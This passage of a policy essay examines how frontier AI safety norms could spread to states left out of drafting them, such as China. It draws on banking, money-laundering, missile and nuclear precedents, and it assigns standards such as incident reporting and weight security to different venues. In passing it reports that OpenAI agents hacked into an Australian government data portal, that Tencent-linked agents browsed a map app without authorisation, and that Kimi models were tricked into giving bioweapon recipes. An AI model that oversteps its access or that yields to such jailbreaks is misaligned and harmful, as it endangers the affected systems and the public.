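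The founders could do more by involving outsiders before the first draft. The Network could publish an outline of its planned guidance on agents and ask non-members which failures they have seen. It could also invite a laboratory in India or Indonesia to repeat one of its tests, which would cost little if the test used a downloadable model. It would then be reasonable for ISO/IEC to adopt a reporting template that few countries dispute, but a document that ranks dangers should go through an ordinary project, even if that takes two years longer.

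## Do excluded states adopt safety norms made without them?

Governments sometimes adopt rules that other countries wrote without them, with no vote or treaty. China has done this with rules on banking and money laundering. If it did the same with frontier AI rules, leaving it out of the drafting would matter less.

### Five channels

A safety norm is an expectation about safe conduct, whether or not it appears in a written standard. It can spread to excluded states through five channels, each of which depends on what people on both sides want.

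| Channel | What outsiders must want | What insiders must want or do |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Foreign customers, investors or licences | Make access depend on following the norm |
| Pressure | To avoid a penalty or a bad name | Put up with the cost of imposing the penalty |
| Later admission | A seat, for influence or status | Want the newcomer, and keep the offer open |
| Voluntary copying | A solution to a problem they already have | Publish the method |
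| Contact between experts | Knowledge that documents don't convey | Let their experts talk without giving away secrets |

The channels often work together. A bank may follow foreign rules to win customers while its regulator follows them to impress other regulators, so a single case rarely proves which channel led to adoption.

China's record varies a great deal between cases.

| Norms | Could China help write them? | What China did | Outcome |
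|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee's banking rules | Not until 2009 | Began applying the 1988 rules in 2003 | Joined in 2009, then went beyond the next set of rules |
| Financial Action Task Force's rules on money laundering | Not as a member until 2007 | Became an observer in 2005, passed a law in 2006 | Joined in 2007, with large gaps |
| Missile Technology Control Regime's export guidelines | No | Made pledges from 1992, issued export rules in 2002, applied in 2004 | Not admitted |
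| American nuclear weapons safety technology | No | Held exchanges with US laboratories in the 1990s | Exchanges ended amid accusations of spying |
| ISO and ISO/IEC risk management standards | Yes | Adopted one unchanged and drew on another | National AI risk standard in 2025 |

### How banking rules spread

The Basel Committee began in 1974 as a group of bank supervisors from rich economies. Its 1988 accord required banks to hold capital, money that can absorb losses, equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted for risk. More than 100 countries had implemented the accord by the late 1990s, according to Quillin, although it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had campaigned systematically for it to spread.

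Market access explains much of this. When a bank from a non-member country wants to open in a member country, the host regulator has to check whether the bank's home country supervises it properly. Knaack (2017), in *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance*, adds that banks under strict rules can raise money more cheaply because investors consider them less risky. Three days after international sanctions on Iran ended in January 2016, its central bank governor promised to adopt the latest Basel rules, hoping to reconnect Iranian banks with foreign lenders.

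China came late to the Basel banking standards, partly because it had hardly any commercial banks to regulate when the first ones came out in 1988. The Basel Committee (2009) invited China and six other countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, to join. China then wrote rules stricter than Basel III, the package the committee agreed after the financial crisis, and applied them ahead of the international timetable.

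Membership may not have caused this. Knaack notes that the new rules cost Chinese banks little because their finances were already strong. The banks also wanted to expand abroad, where few people trusted Chinese supervision, and some officials wanted to curb domestic lending after the 2008–09 stimulus. *Why Has Basel III Become Hard Law for China* (Xi 2016) gives membership a larger role, arguing that China's bank regulator pushed in Basel for the rules it favoured, then cited China's international commitments when enforcing them against powerful state-owned banks. Knaack doubts that China had much influence in the committee, but both accounts describe officials who already wanted stricter rules and found a foreign standard useful.

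### Adopting a text and following it

A country adopts a standard when it writes the text into its own rules. It follows the standard when regulators enforce those rules and companies change what they do. The difference matters for every claim that a norm has spread, because comparing texts is much easier than observing conduct.

Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, examined whether poorer countries outside the Basel Committee adopted its banking rules. In a 2015 survey of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries, 19 had adopted none of the 22 components of the newer Basel rules. Another 21 had adopted between one and nine, and no country had adopted more than 13. "Adopting Basel" could mean very different things even in neighbouring countries, since Kenya had adopted nine components while Tanzania still used the 1988 accord.

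Politicians backed the rules to attract foreign investment, local banks to expand abroad, and regulators to win the respect of their peers. Concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason for adoption. Those motives can produce what scholars call "mock compliance", in which a government issues the rules to please foreigners and doesn't enforce them. Some governments also lack the staff to enforce them. Under the 1988 accord, a clerk could work out a bank's required capital with a few sums on paper, but the 2004 version could require more than 200 million calculations for a large bank.

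The same could easily happen with the biological test described earlier. A government that wanted foreign investment might require the test by law, then accept whatever result the developer reported. A survey of laws would count that country as an adopter.

### Public lists and a path to membership

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, put direct pressure on outsiders. In 2000 and 2001 it examined 47 countries and territories and publicly named 23 of them as non-cooperative. Banks elsewhere were supposed to take special care when dealing with those places, which made business with them slower and more expensive. By October 2006 none was left on the list, according to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*. Russia, which was named in 2000, became a full member in June 2003, according to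 the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Plenary Report* (2003).

China was never on that list, so its case is better evidence about later admission. Under the FATF's published conditions, a country that wanted to join had to commit at the political level to applying the recommendations within about three years and accept regular assessments, among other things (Congressional Research Service, 2008). China promised to apply the recommendations and undergo an evaluation, and the FATF then welcomed it as an observer (FATF, 2005). China also had to pass an anti-money-laundering law (Moir, *China FATF bid to heat up war on dirty money*), which it did in late 2006. It became the 34th member in June 2007.

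China was still far from full compliance. FATF's evaluation found it fully compliant with 8 of the 49 recommendations, largely or partially compliant with 32 and non-compliant with 9, according to the Civic Research Institute's *FATF Mutual Evaluation of China Finds Rapid Progress, But Significant Deficiencies* (2007). Britain, evaluated at about the same time, was fully compliant with 24. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of China* (2007) called it a major shortcoming that investigators in China couldn't find out who ultimately owned a company.

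The FATF and China each had their own reasons for wanting China to join. The FATF could hardly claim to protect the world's financial system without China, and Central Banking's *Chinense membership of FATF* reported that membership was expected to help Chinese banks expand overseas. China passed a new law before the FATF admitted it and promised to do further work afterwards. By admitting China at that point, the FATF gave up the chance to demand more as a condition of membership.

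The FATF also had help from a universal body. In 2005 the UN Security Council urged all member states to apply the FATF's recommendations, so a government that disliked the FATF could say it was responding to the UN. The FATF is therefore a poor example of a small group succeeding entirely on its own.

### Why missile pledges did not lead to membership

The G7 governments created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 as an informal arrangement to limit exports of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. China first promised to observe the regime's guidelines in 1992, when the United States lifted sanctions it had imposed over missile transfers to Pakistan. China's 2002 export regulations included a control list similar to the MTCR's.

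By the time China applied to join in 2004, its formal commitments had moved much closer to the regime's rules. But members decide on admission by consensus, and they never admitted China. American officials continued to accuse Chinese companies of selling missile technology abroad. Either China was not enforcing its rules or it interpreted its pledges more narrowly than the United States did.

The FATF admitted China despite obvious gaps in its compliance, so imperfect compliance can't fully explain why the MTCR has kept China out. MTCR members share information about suppliers and buyers, which a member that was itself a doubtful supplier could misuse. The FATF's members risked less by admitting China early. An AI venue that only wrote reporting rules would be in a similar position to the FATF, but if its members exchanged jailbreaks and attack methods, it would face the same risk of misuse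 as the MTCR.

The pledges still had some effect. American negotiators had a text to cite when they complained, and Chinese officials had export regulations they could choose to use against a company. But the two governments had no agreed way to judge compliance, so they could argue for years about whether China had earned a seat.

### Sharing nuclear safety technology with rivals

A state can also try to make its rival safer directly. Permissive action links (PALs) are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States had good reason to want them on Soviet weapons, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that destroyed American cities.

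In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States managed to share nuclear safety and security technology with some countries and not others. He argues that it depends on how complicated the technology is. The idea of a basic lock is easy to pass on. In December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, a senior Pentagon official gave a public speech describing permissive action links (PALs), which are locks against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Soviet engineers could design their own from there, without the Americans handing over a blueprint or seeing inside a Soviet weapon.

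Advanced locks and systems for tracking nuclear material are much harder to share. Engineers have to explain how the parts fit together and what tends to go wrong, and in doing so they can easily reveal something about their own weapons. Ding argues that this kind of sharing needs scientists who have worked together long enough to trust each other and to know what they can safely discuss. American and Russian laboratories built such relationships in the 1990s and worked together to secure Russian nuclear material.

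American and Chinese laboratories also began exchanges in the 1990s, but these were still fairly new when a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American weapon designs. The exchanges stopped, and the United States is not known to have given China advanced PAL technology.

Politics does not seem to explain the failure with China better than complexity does. The spying accusations certainly ended the exchanges, but the Americans had shared the basic idea with Moscow in December 1962, when relations were at least as bad. Hostility seems to do the most damage when sharing requires people to meet repeatedly.

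Civil nuclear work went better. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) remembers China as a latecomer eager to learn and the Americans as eager to resume scientific ties. The two governments jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. In *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, Brandt and Hecker (2023) describe a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protection against nuclear terrorism. Rivalry has since derailed the official contacts, according to the non-profit NTI (2026). It helped bring experts from both countries back to the centre for unofficial talks in July.

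Ding told Schmidt Sciences that China often leads the world on safety measures in civil aviation and nuclear power. This suggests that China can follow demanding safety norms as well as adopt them. But China belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, so its record in those industries isn't evidence that norms spread well to states outside the bodies that set them.

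Some AI safety practice resembles the basic lock because it can be explained in a sentence, such as the rule that evaluators should keep a set of questions untouched until the final run. Protecting model weights against a foreign intelligence service is more like the advanced lock, since the people who know how to do it can't explain it fully without describing their own defences. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting. It also argues that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. Talks on incident reports might therefore be worth having even if the reports contained little detail.

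### What China has taken from ISO

China has a vote in ISO and ISO/IEC, and it has adopted some of their texts directly as national standards. Its general risk management standard, GB/T 24353-2022, is identical to ISO 31000. In October 2025 it published GB/T 46347-2025, on how well an organisation manages AI risks. That standard draws on GB/T 24353, ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI safety framework from TC260, the Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026).

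The new standard grades an organisation on six areas of risk management, including planning, assessment and monitoring. European standards writers also use ISO/IEC 23894, so a company that has prepared for the EU's AI Act might be able to reuse part of its work in China. This overlap is a benefit of working through universal bodies, and none of the allied venues has a similar one with China.

But the agreement is much more about procedure than about which risks to look for. The Chinese standard treats discrimination, biased data, invasions of privacy, deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which people see only content that suits them, as core sources of risk. These are not the severe risks for which developers write frontier frameworks. Under ISO 31000, each organisation decides what its risks are, so two countries can use the same text and look for different things.

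It's also too early to say whether Chinese companies follow the standard. It is voluntary, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute has announced trial assessments in software, internet, finance and defence companies. SESEC expects the standard to become, in practice, a condition for entering the market, as other voluntary Chinese standards have. If so, companies will have a strong reason to obtain a good grade, but a good grade may not mean that they manage risk better.

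For frontier risks, China has learned more through copying and personal contact than through international standards. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI resembles those of Western companies, although ISO/IEC has no standard for such frameworks. The idea of a Chinese safety institute also spread among people who knew each other. Chinese scientists signed international statements on catastrophic AI risk in 2023, and some helped oversee the *International AI Safety Report*. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the American researcher Max Tegmark's suggestion that China should have its own institute. Eight months later, China presented CnAISDA in Paris.

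Singer and colleagues describe this as ideas spreading between political systems without a formal international institution. However, mainly the outward form spread, since CnAISDA does not appear to test models itself.

### The norms nobody studied

These cases probably make diffusion look easier than it is. Researchers study Basel and the FATF because their rules reached so many countries, and a safety code that outsiders ignored may never have been studied. A fair estimate would require listing all the norms that closed groups wrote in some period and counting how many spread. Nobody seems to have done this for safety standards.

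The MTCR and the exchanges with Chinese weapons laboratories are useful partly because they turned out badly, but they are also famous cases. Jones partly avoids this selection problem by including countries that resisted the Basel rules. Ethiopia, for instance, was the only one of her eleven cases that had adopted none of the newer components by January 2019. But even she studies how outsiders responded to rules that were already prominent.

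Both of the big successes also come from finance, where a few countries control access to something almost every other country needs. They are weaker evidence for an industry where no small group of countries has that control.

### Which channels exist for frontier AI?

The need for market access puts much less pressure on AI developers than on banks to adopt standards made without them. A foreign bank needs permission to open a branch in London, but anyone there can download a Chinese model without waiting for it to be certified. Chinese developers also have a large home market to fall back on. They face more pressure when they sell a hosted service or win a contract with a foreign company, since the customer can ask for test results. SESEC reports that Huawei, Alibaba and other companies met officials in April 2026 to discuss Chinese AI companies' difficulties with standards overseas, and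 that the meeting concluded standards had become critical for access to those markets. Market access could therefore affect Alibaba's cloud business in Europe while having almost no effect on a laboratory that publishes its models' weights.

Pressure would work only if states could lift the penalty by acting more safely. The FATF's list worked because countries could get off it by changing their laws. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips and has put Chinese organisations on its Entity List, but mostly for military and strategic reasons. A Chinese developer that passed every safety test therefore could not expect more chips. Hosting sites and cloud companies could refuse unsafe models, but some would lose business, and copies would remain online elsewhere.

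Excluded states currently have almost no route to later admission. The Network of AI safety institutes has not published conditions that China could meet, and it isn't taking new members. Observer status would be a modest offer, and the FATF obtained a good deal of legislation by starting with it. It would still require Chinese officials who wanted the seat and American officials willing to grant it, and the second condition looks harder to meet.

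Voluntary copying is the strongest channel. A laboratory in Shanghai can download the Network's guidance and use it the same day without permission. It would have good reason to copy a method that made its scores more reliable, because it needs to know how well its own models work, but much less reason to copy a rule that delays a release. Copying will therefore tend to spread measurement methods faster than rules that restrain developers.

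Contact between experts could help with what isn't explained in documents, such as how to tell when a model has recognised that it is being tested. Experts already meet at scientific meetings, and Singapore and Britain have had contacts with Chinese laboratories, but one spying scandal could end much of this contact.

Adoption can also be slow. China began applying the first Basel accord 15 years after its publication and joined the FATF 18 years after it was founded. A state can copy a test method almost immediately, but adopting a norm that requires new laws, a track record and an invitation could easily take longer than several generations of models.

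## Which safety standards belong in which venue?

Different parts of frontier safety may suit different venues because only some of them require governments to agree. A Chinese laboratory can copy a test method without asking anyone, but two governments that want to warn each other about AI accidents have to agree on how to do it.

### Fort's three groups of countries

A few months before the Network first met in 2024, Kristina Fort compared three possible groups in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*: the signatories of the Seoul declaration; the United States and China, with or without the other signatories; and SC 42.

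| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards that suit it | Fort's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Process, measurement and product testing | Safety thresholds |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology and interfaces | Shared methods for interpretability |

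These ratings are Fort's judgements, which she gives reasons for but doesn't calculate from data. She discusses feasibility separately and considers SC 42 the easiest to use, since it already had 31 published AI standards and 35 in development. Most institutes in the first group would need wider mandates and more staff, and the second group would need strong political support.

Two of the ratings look doubtful. Fort rates the Seoul group's legitimacy "Low" in her table, but in the text she says only that its exclusivity might "slightly decrease" legitimacy. She rates the US–China group "Medium", although she expects it to work behind closed doors and to leave out industry, civil society and most poorer countries. The higher rating makes sense if the other Seoul signatories also take part, because the group then includes the whole Seoul group plus China. But Fort also suggests limiting it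 to one American and one Chinese institution to keep it fast. Two countries would be quicker than twelve parties, but Indonesia would have little reason to consider their agreement more legitimate than one among the Seoul signatories.

Fort's "Low" rating for SC 42's expertise is also too broad. Fort gives this rating because SC 42's members are general standards organisations, which know less about AI than the safety institutes do. However, experts appointed by those members do the drafting, and some of them know the subject well. Singapore is leading the project on testing generative AI, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42 among the standards efforts the company takes part in. The rating is fair for a biological-risk test, where experience with unreleased models matters, but not for a list of definitions.

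Fort's choice of interpretability for SC 42 is harder to defend. Researchers use interpretability methods to try to work out what is happening inside a model. NIST's 2024 plan, which Fort cites, listed these methods among topics that needed more scientific groundwork before anyone standardised them. By her own ratings, SC 42 would be slow to write such a standard, slow to correct it and short of people who understood it.

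### A Network with several kinds of member

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed changing the Network itself. Their plan has three tiers:

- Core members are countries with an established safety institute. They vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares, so they also need strong cybersecurity.
- Associate members are countries whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, or which core members are reluctant to work with closely. They join working groups and see some of the material, but do not vote.
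- Observers include companies, universities, international organisations and individual experts. They contribute to particular projects.

Chinese organisations could enter as associates or observers. Adan and colleagues mention prominent individuals, university centres and technical research organisations as candidates. Their participation would let the Network use Chinese expertise without giving the Chinese government a vote. The core members could test this through a working group with a fixed end date, and not renew the group if the trial went badly.

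The plan has some awkward consequences. A strict reading of the criteria might have put Kenya and Australia in the second tier, because neither had an institute in 2024. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would hold permanent seats on the secretariat, and one to three other members would rotate. That would make the Network look more like an Anglo-American project. China might also refuse to rank below countries that have no frontier developers, although its universities could still find it useful to join a working group.

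### OpenAI's plan for American leadership

OpenAI proposed a more centralised plan in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026. It asked the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, particularly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors.

*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the standards would cover three areas. The first is how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research inside a company happens without people. The second is human oversight, such as which automated research should trigger an immediate review. The third is how to classify and report incidents, using common severity levels. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address,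 OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, that the incident standards should apply during testing as well as after release.

OpenAI says the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to make them law. Leaving that choice to governments makes agreement easier, because Japan and Australia could share a severity scale even if only Australia required companies to use it. It also suits OpenAI, since developers would have no new legal duty until a government created one.

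The plan builds on the Network and would run standard-setting through CAISI and national industry bodies. OpenAI names institutes in ten countries, a list that omits China but includes Germany and India, which are not among the Network's ten members. OpenAI had been more open to China in May, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that China could join (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026)). In July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would offer the technology to countries and companies that took part and followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

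ISO/IEC could play a part in the September plan if the "national industry bodies" include organisations such as ANSI, which represents the United States in ISO. But the main work would go through CAISI, which the Commerce Department has told to ensure American dominance of AI standards. This conflicts with another of OpenAI's principles, that the standards should not favour particular countries. A Brazilian official, for example, could accept all of the plan's technical content and still doubt that CAISI would be a neutral host.

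### What have the United States and China agreed?

The two governments had planned to start formal talks on AI after a summit in May 2026. 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that disagreements over scope and timing delayed them. The first discussion took place within trade negotiations in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. They considered notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

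Later that week Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Before they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

| Subject | What officials announced | Position after Shenzhen |
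|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Not yet working in November |
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in September, with an exchange due by November | The leaders discussed AI and promised more cooperation |
| Methods for testing models | Bessent expected an exchange | Neither government appears to have announced one |
| Military use | A human must be involved in any major military operation, by Bessent's account | A statement of principle |
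| "Joint guardrails" | Announced by Trump on 20 November | No details of content, timing or application |

The last row comes from KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), which describes the trip as producing mostly agreements to keep talking. Xi was similarly general, calling for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

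An incident channel needs a shared definition of an incident and a named contact at each end. Without these, an American official who learns of a runaway agent may not know whether to call Beijing or whom to ask for. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

Fort rates the responsiveness of a US–China group as "Medium", which now looks generous. Six months after the May summit, the two governments had no working channel, whereas the Network completed its pilot test about six months after the Seoul statement. The comparison is a little unfair, because running a public benchmark is easier than arranging a crisis line between rivals. But the delay came from disagreements about what to discuss, which could easily recur over any joint standard.

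### What can rivals safely share?

Sharing safety work with a rival is risky if it helps the rival build a stronger model or carry out an attack. Adan and colleagues' list of low-risk information includes evaluation software, plans for what to test, how a country set up its institute, and how it defines an AI incident.

Their list was written for the Network, whose members are mostly friendly, so sharing it with a rival takes some care. A definition of an incident would give China no new capability. A list of tests can safely include "help with biological weapons", but naming the particular steps that worry American experts is riskier. Even a harmless exchange can give people a reason to meet regularly, and Jeffrey Ding's work on nuclear safety suggests that rivals need the relationships formed this way before they can share anything complicated.

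Bessent's exchange of testing practices could start with the Network's guidance. Because the guidance is already public, American officials would reveal nothing by going through it with Chinese evaluators, and they might learn where Chinese practice differs. Sharing results from unreleased models would be much harder, because testing depends on the companies' consent, and OpenAI would presumably object more to giving results to China than to Canada.

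### Where five items could go

Four considerations seem to matter most in choosing a venue for a standard: how quickly its content changes, how dangerous that content is to disclose, who has to act on it, and how much it depends on a choice about acceptable risk. These considerations lead to the following division.

| Item | Main venue | Work for others |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | SC 42 | Institutes draft new terms |
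| Incident reporting | US–China dialogue for urgent warnings between the two | The Network writes a severity scale that any country can use |
| Biological-risk test | A few institutes with secure facilities | SC 42 later publishes the reporting rules |
| Weight security | Allied security agencies, working with developers | SC 27 keeps the general rules on information security |
| Capability thresholds | National governments and the EU | The Network defines the levels they choose from |

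**Terminology** belongs in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. Definitions are harmless to publish, and every other standard depends on them. Definitions of words such as "safeguard" and "incident" should last through several generations of models. China, India and Brazil can vote on definitions in SC 42, and a definition from ISO/IEC carries more weight in trade law than one from the Network.

SC 42 may be too late, though, because California and the EU already have rules for frontier developers, and regulators and courts could settle on different meanings before a three-year project finishes. Governments also argue about words for political reasons. After the September summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.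 The institutes could reduce the delay by publishing a short working glossary now and offering it to SC 42 as a draft. A term that decides which companies a law covers, such as "frontier AI", probably still has to be defined in the law itself.

**Incident reporting.** The United States and China need to be able to warn each other directly, because each could mistake the other's accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in either country. In October, an American-linked security team reported that a "fleet" of agents connected to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during evaluations of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting (Khaleej Times,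 *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). The same explanation would be much harder to believe if the agents had entered a more sensitive target, such as a power company's network.

Fort also assigned incident response to a US–China group, but a wider group should write the severity scale because incidents harm other countries too. OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, and a direct line between the United States and China would not have warned Australia. The Network could write the scale, and Australia, China and the United States could all use the same form.

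Nobody has to use a shared incident form honestly. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid of disclosing anything that could damage their reputations. American companies have disclosed more, but they have similar reasons to delay, and a government might keep quiet about an incident that revealed a weakness in its defences. The form can't solve this, but it might help a little if the first notice contained only the time, the affected system and a statement that the event was unintended, since a short notice is less embarrassing and reveals less. China could still suspect that an American "accident" was a cover for spying.

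The questions in a realistic biological-risk test are too dangerous to circulate, so a few institutes that already handle classified material should write them and compare results. Britain and the United States are well placed to start because they already test models jointly. The reporting rules are safe to publish, and SC 42 could adopt them once the institutes have used them for a while, with the questions kept in restricted annexes outside SC 42.

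This leaves out the Chinese companies that publish the strongest downloadable models, which is a serious drawback for a misuse test. American security companies have said that people can trick Moonshot AI's Kimi models into giving recipes for biological weapons, Khaleej Times reports. British and American institutes can download such a model and test it without Moonshot's help, but by then everyone else can download it too. A test before release would be more useful, but a Chinese body would have to run it. China could write its own questions under the same public rules, and the US–China dialogue could compare the two sets on an old model that both sides can download. That would be difficult, because the dialogue has not yet defined an incident.

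Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service requires knowing how such services attack, and some of the likely thieves work for states with seats in ISO/IEC. Developers know their own systems but not everything their governments know about the attackers. Allied security agencies and developers should therefore work out the demanding requirements together, while SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on information security, continues with the general ones.

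One could object that a model stolen from a badly protected laboratory outside the alliance is as dangerous as one stolen from a laboratory inside it. This matters less today than it would for the other items, because the leading Chinese companies publish many of their best weights, so thieves have little reason to steal them. It would matter much more if they stopped. After the dispute over Simon and Speck, a German developer might also suspect that the NSA would recommend defences it knew how to get past. To address this, agencies from several countries could review each requirement, and the public version could specify what level of attacker a defence must withstand without naming the product or method to use.

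**Capability thresholds.** The Network could write a scale of dangerous capabilities, much as the Common Criteria did for assurance, and let governments set their own limits. Fort assigns safety thresholds to the like-minded group, but Adan and colleagues would leave the acceptable level of risk outside the Network because they consider it more a question of values than of evidence. Their view is more convincing, because even close allies can disagree about risk, as the EU and the United States do about AI regulation, and technical staff at an institute have no special authority to settle those disagreements.

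Letting each country set its own limit works badly for weakest-link risks, because one country's lax limit can undo the stricter limits of others. A developer could also move to wherever the threshold is highest. These problems justify an exception for the most extreme capabilities, where governments could agree on a common limit while each country sets its own limits for less extreme ones. The United States and China would both have to accept the common limit. Trump's "joint guardrails" could in principle become such a limit, and in another policy statement OpenAI promises to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But Chan considers a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, so for now governments can realistically adopt only national thresholds.

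### The cost of using many venues

This division would involve at least five kinds of venue: SC 42, the Network, the US–China dialogue, the allied security agencies and national governments. Any two of them could contradict each other. If the Network calls an event a level 3 incident and the dialogue calls it minor, officials may lose time arguing about the label. Several groups would also invite the same few people who have run biological tests at once. Large countries could cope with this more easily than Kenya could.

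Fort expected the safety institutes to keep the tracks consistent by taking part in all of them. That would work well for the first three items in SC 42 and the Network, where institute staff can take a draft from one body to the other. It would work less well for the US–China talks, because they began as part of a trade negotiation and the Treasury Secretary has led them for the United States. China's institute, CnAISDA, also isn't in the Network.

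OpenAI's plan would reduce the burden by making CAISI the centre of the work. One organisation could keep the terms and severity levels consistent, but other countries would depend on an American agency whose own government recently stopped it from publishing most of its assessments. A small secretariat for the Network, as Adan and colleagues propose, would be less efficient at first but easier for outsiders to accept, especially if it rotated among members. It could start by maintaining one public glossary and one incident form, and by applying for the liaison status with SC 42 that the Network still lacks.
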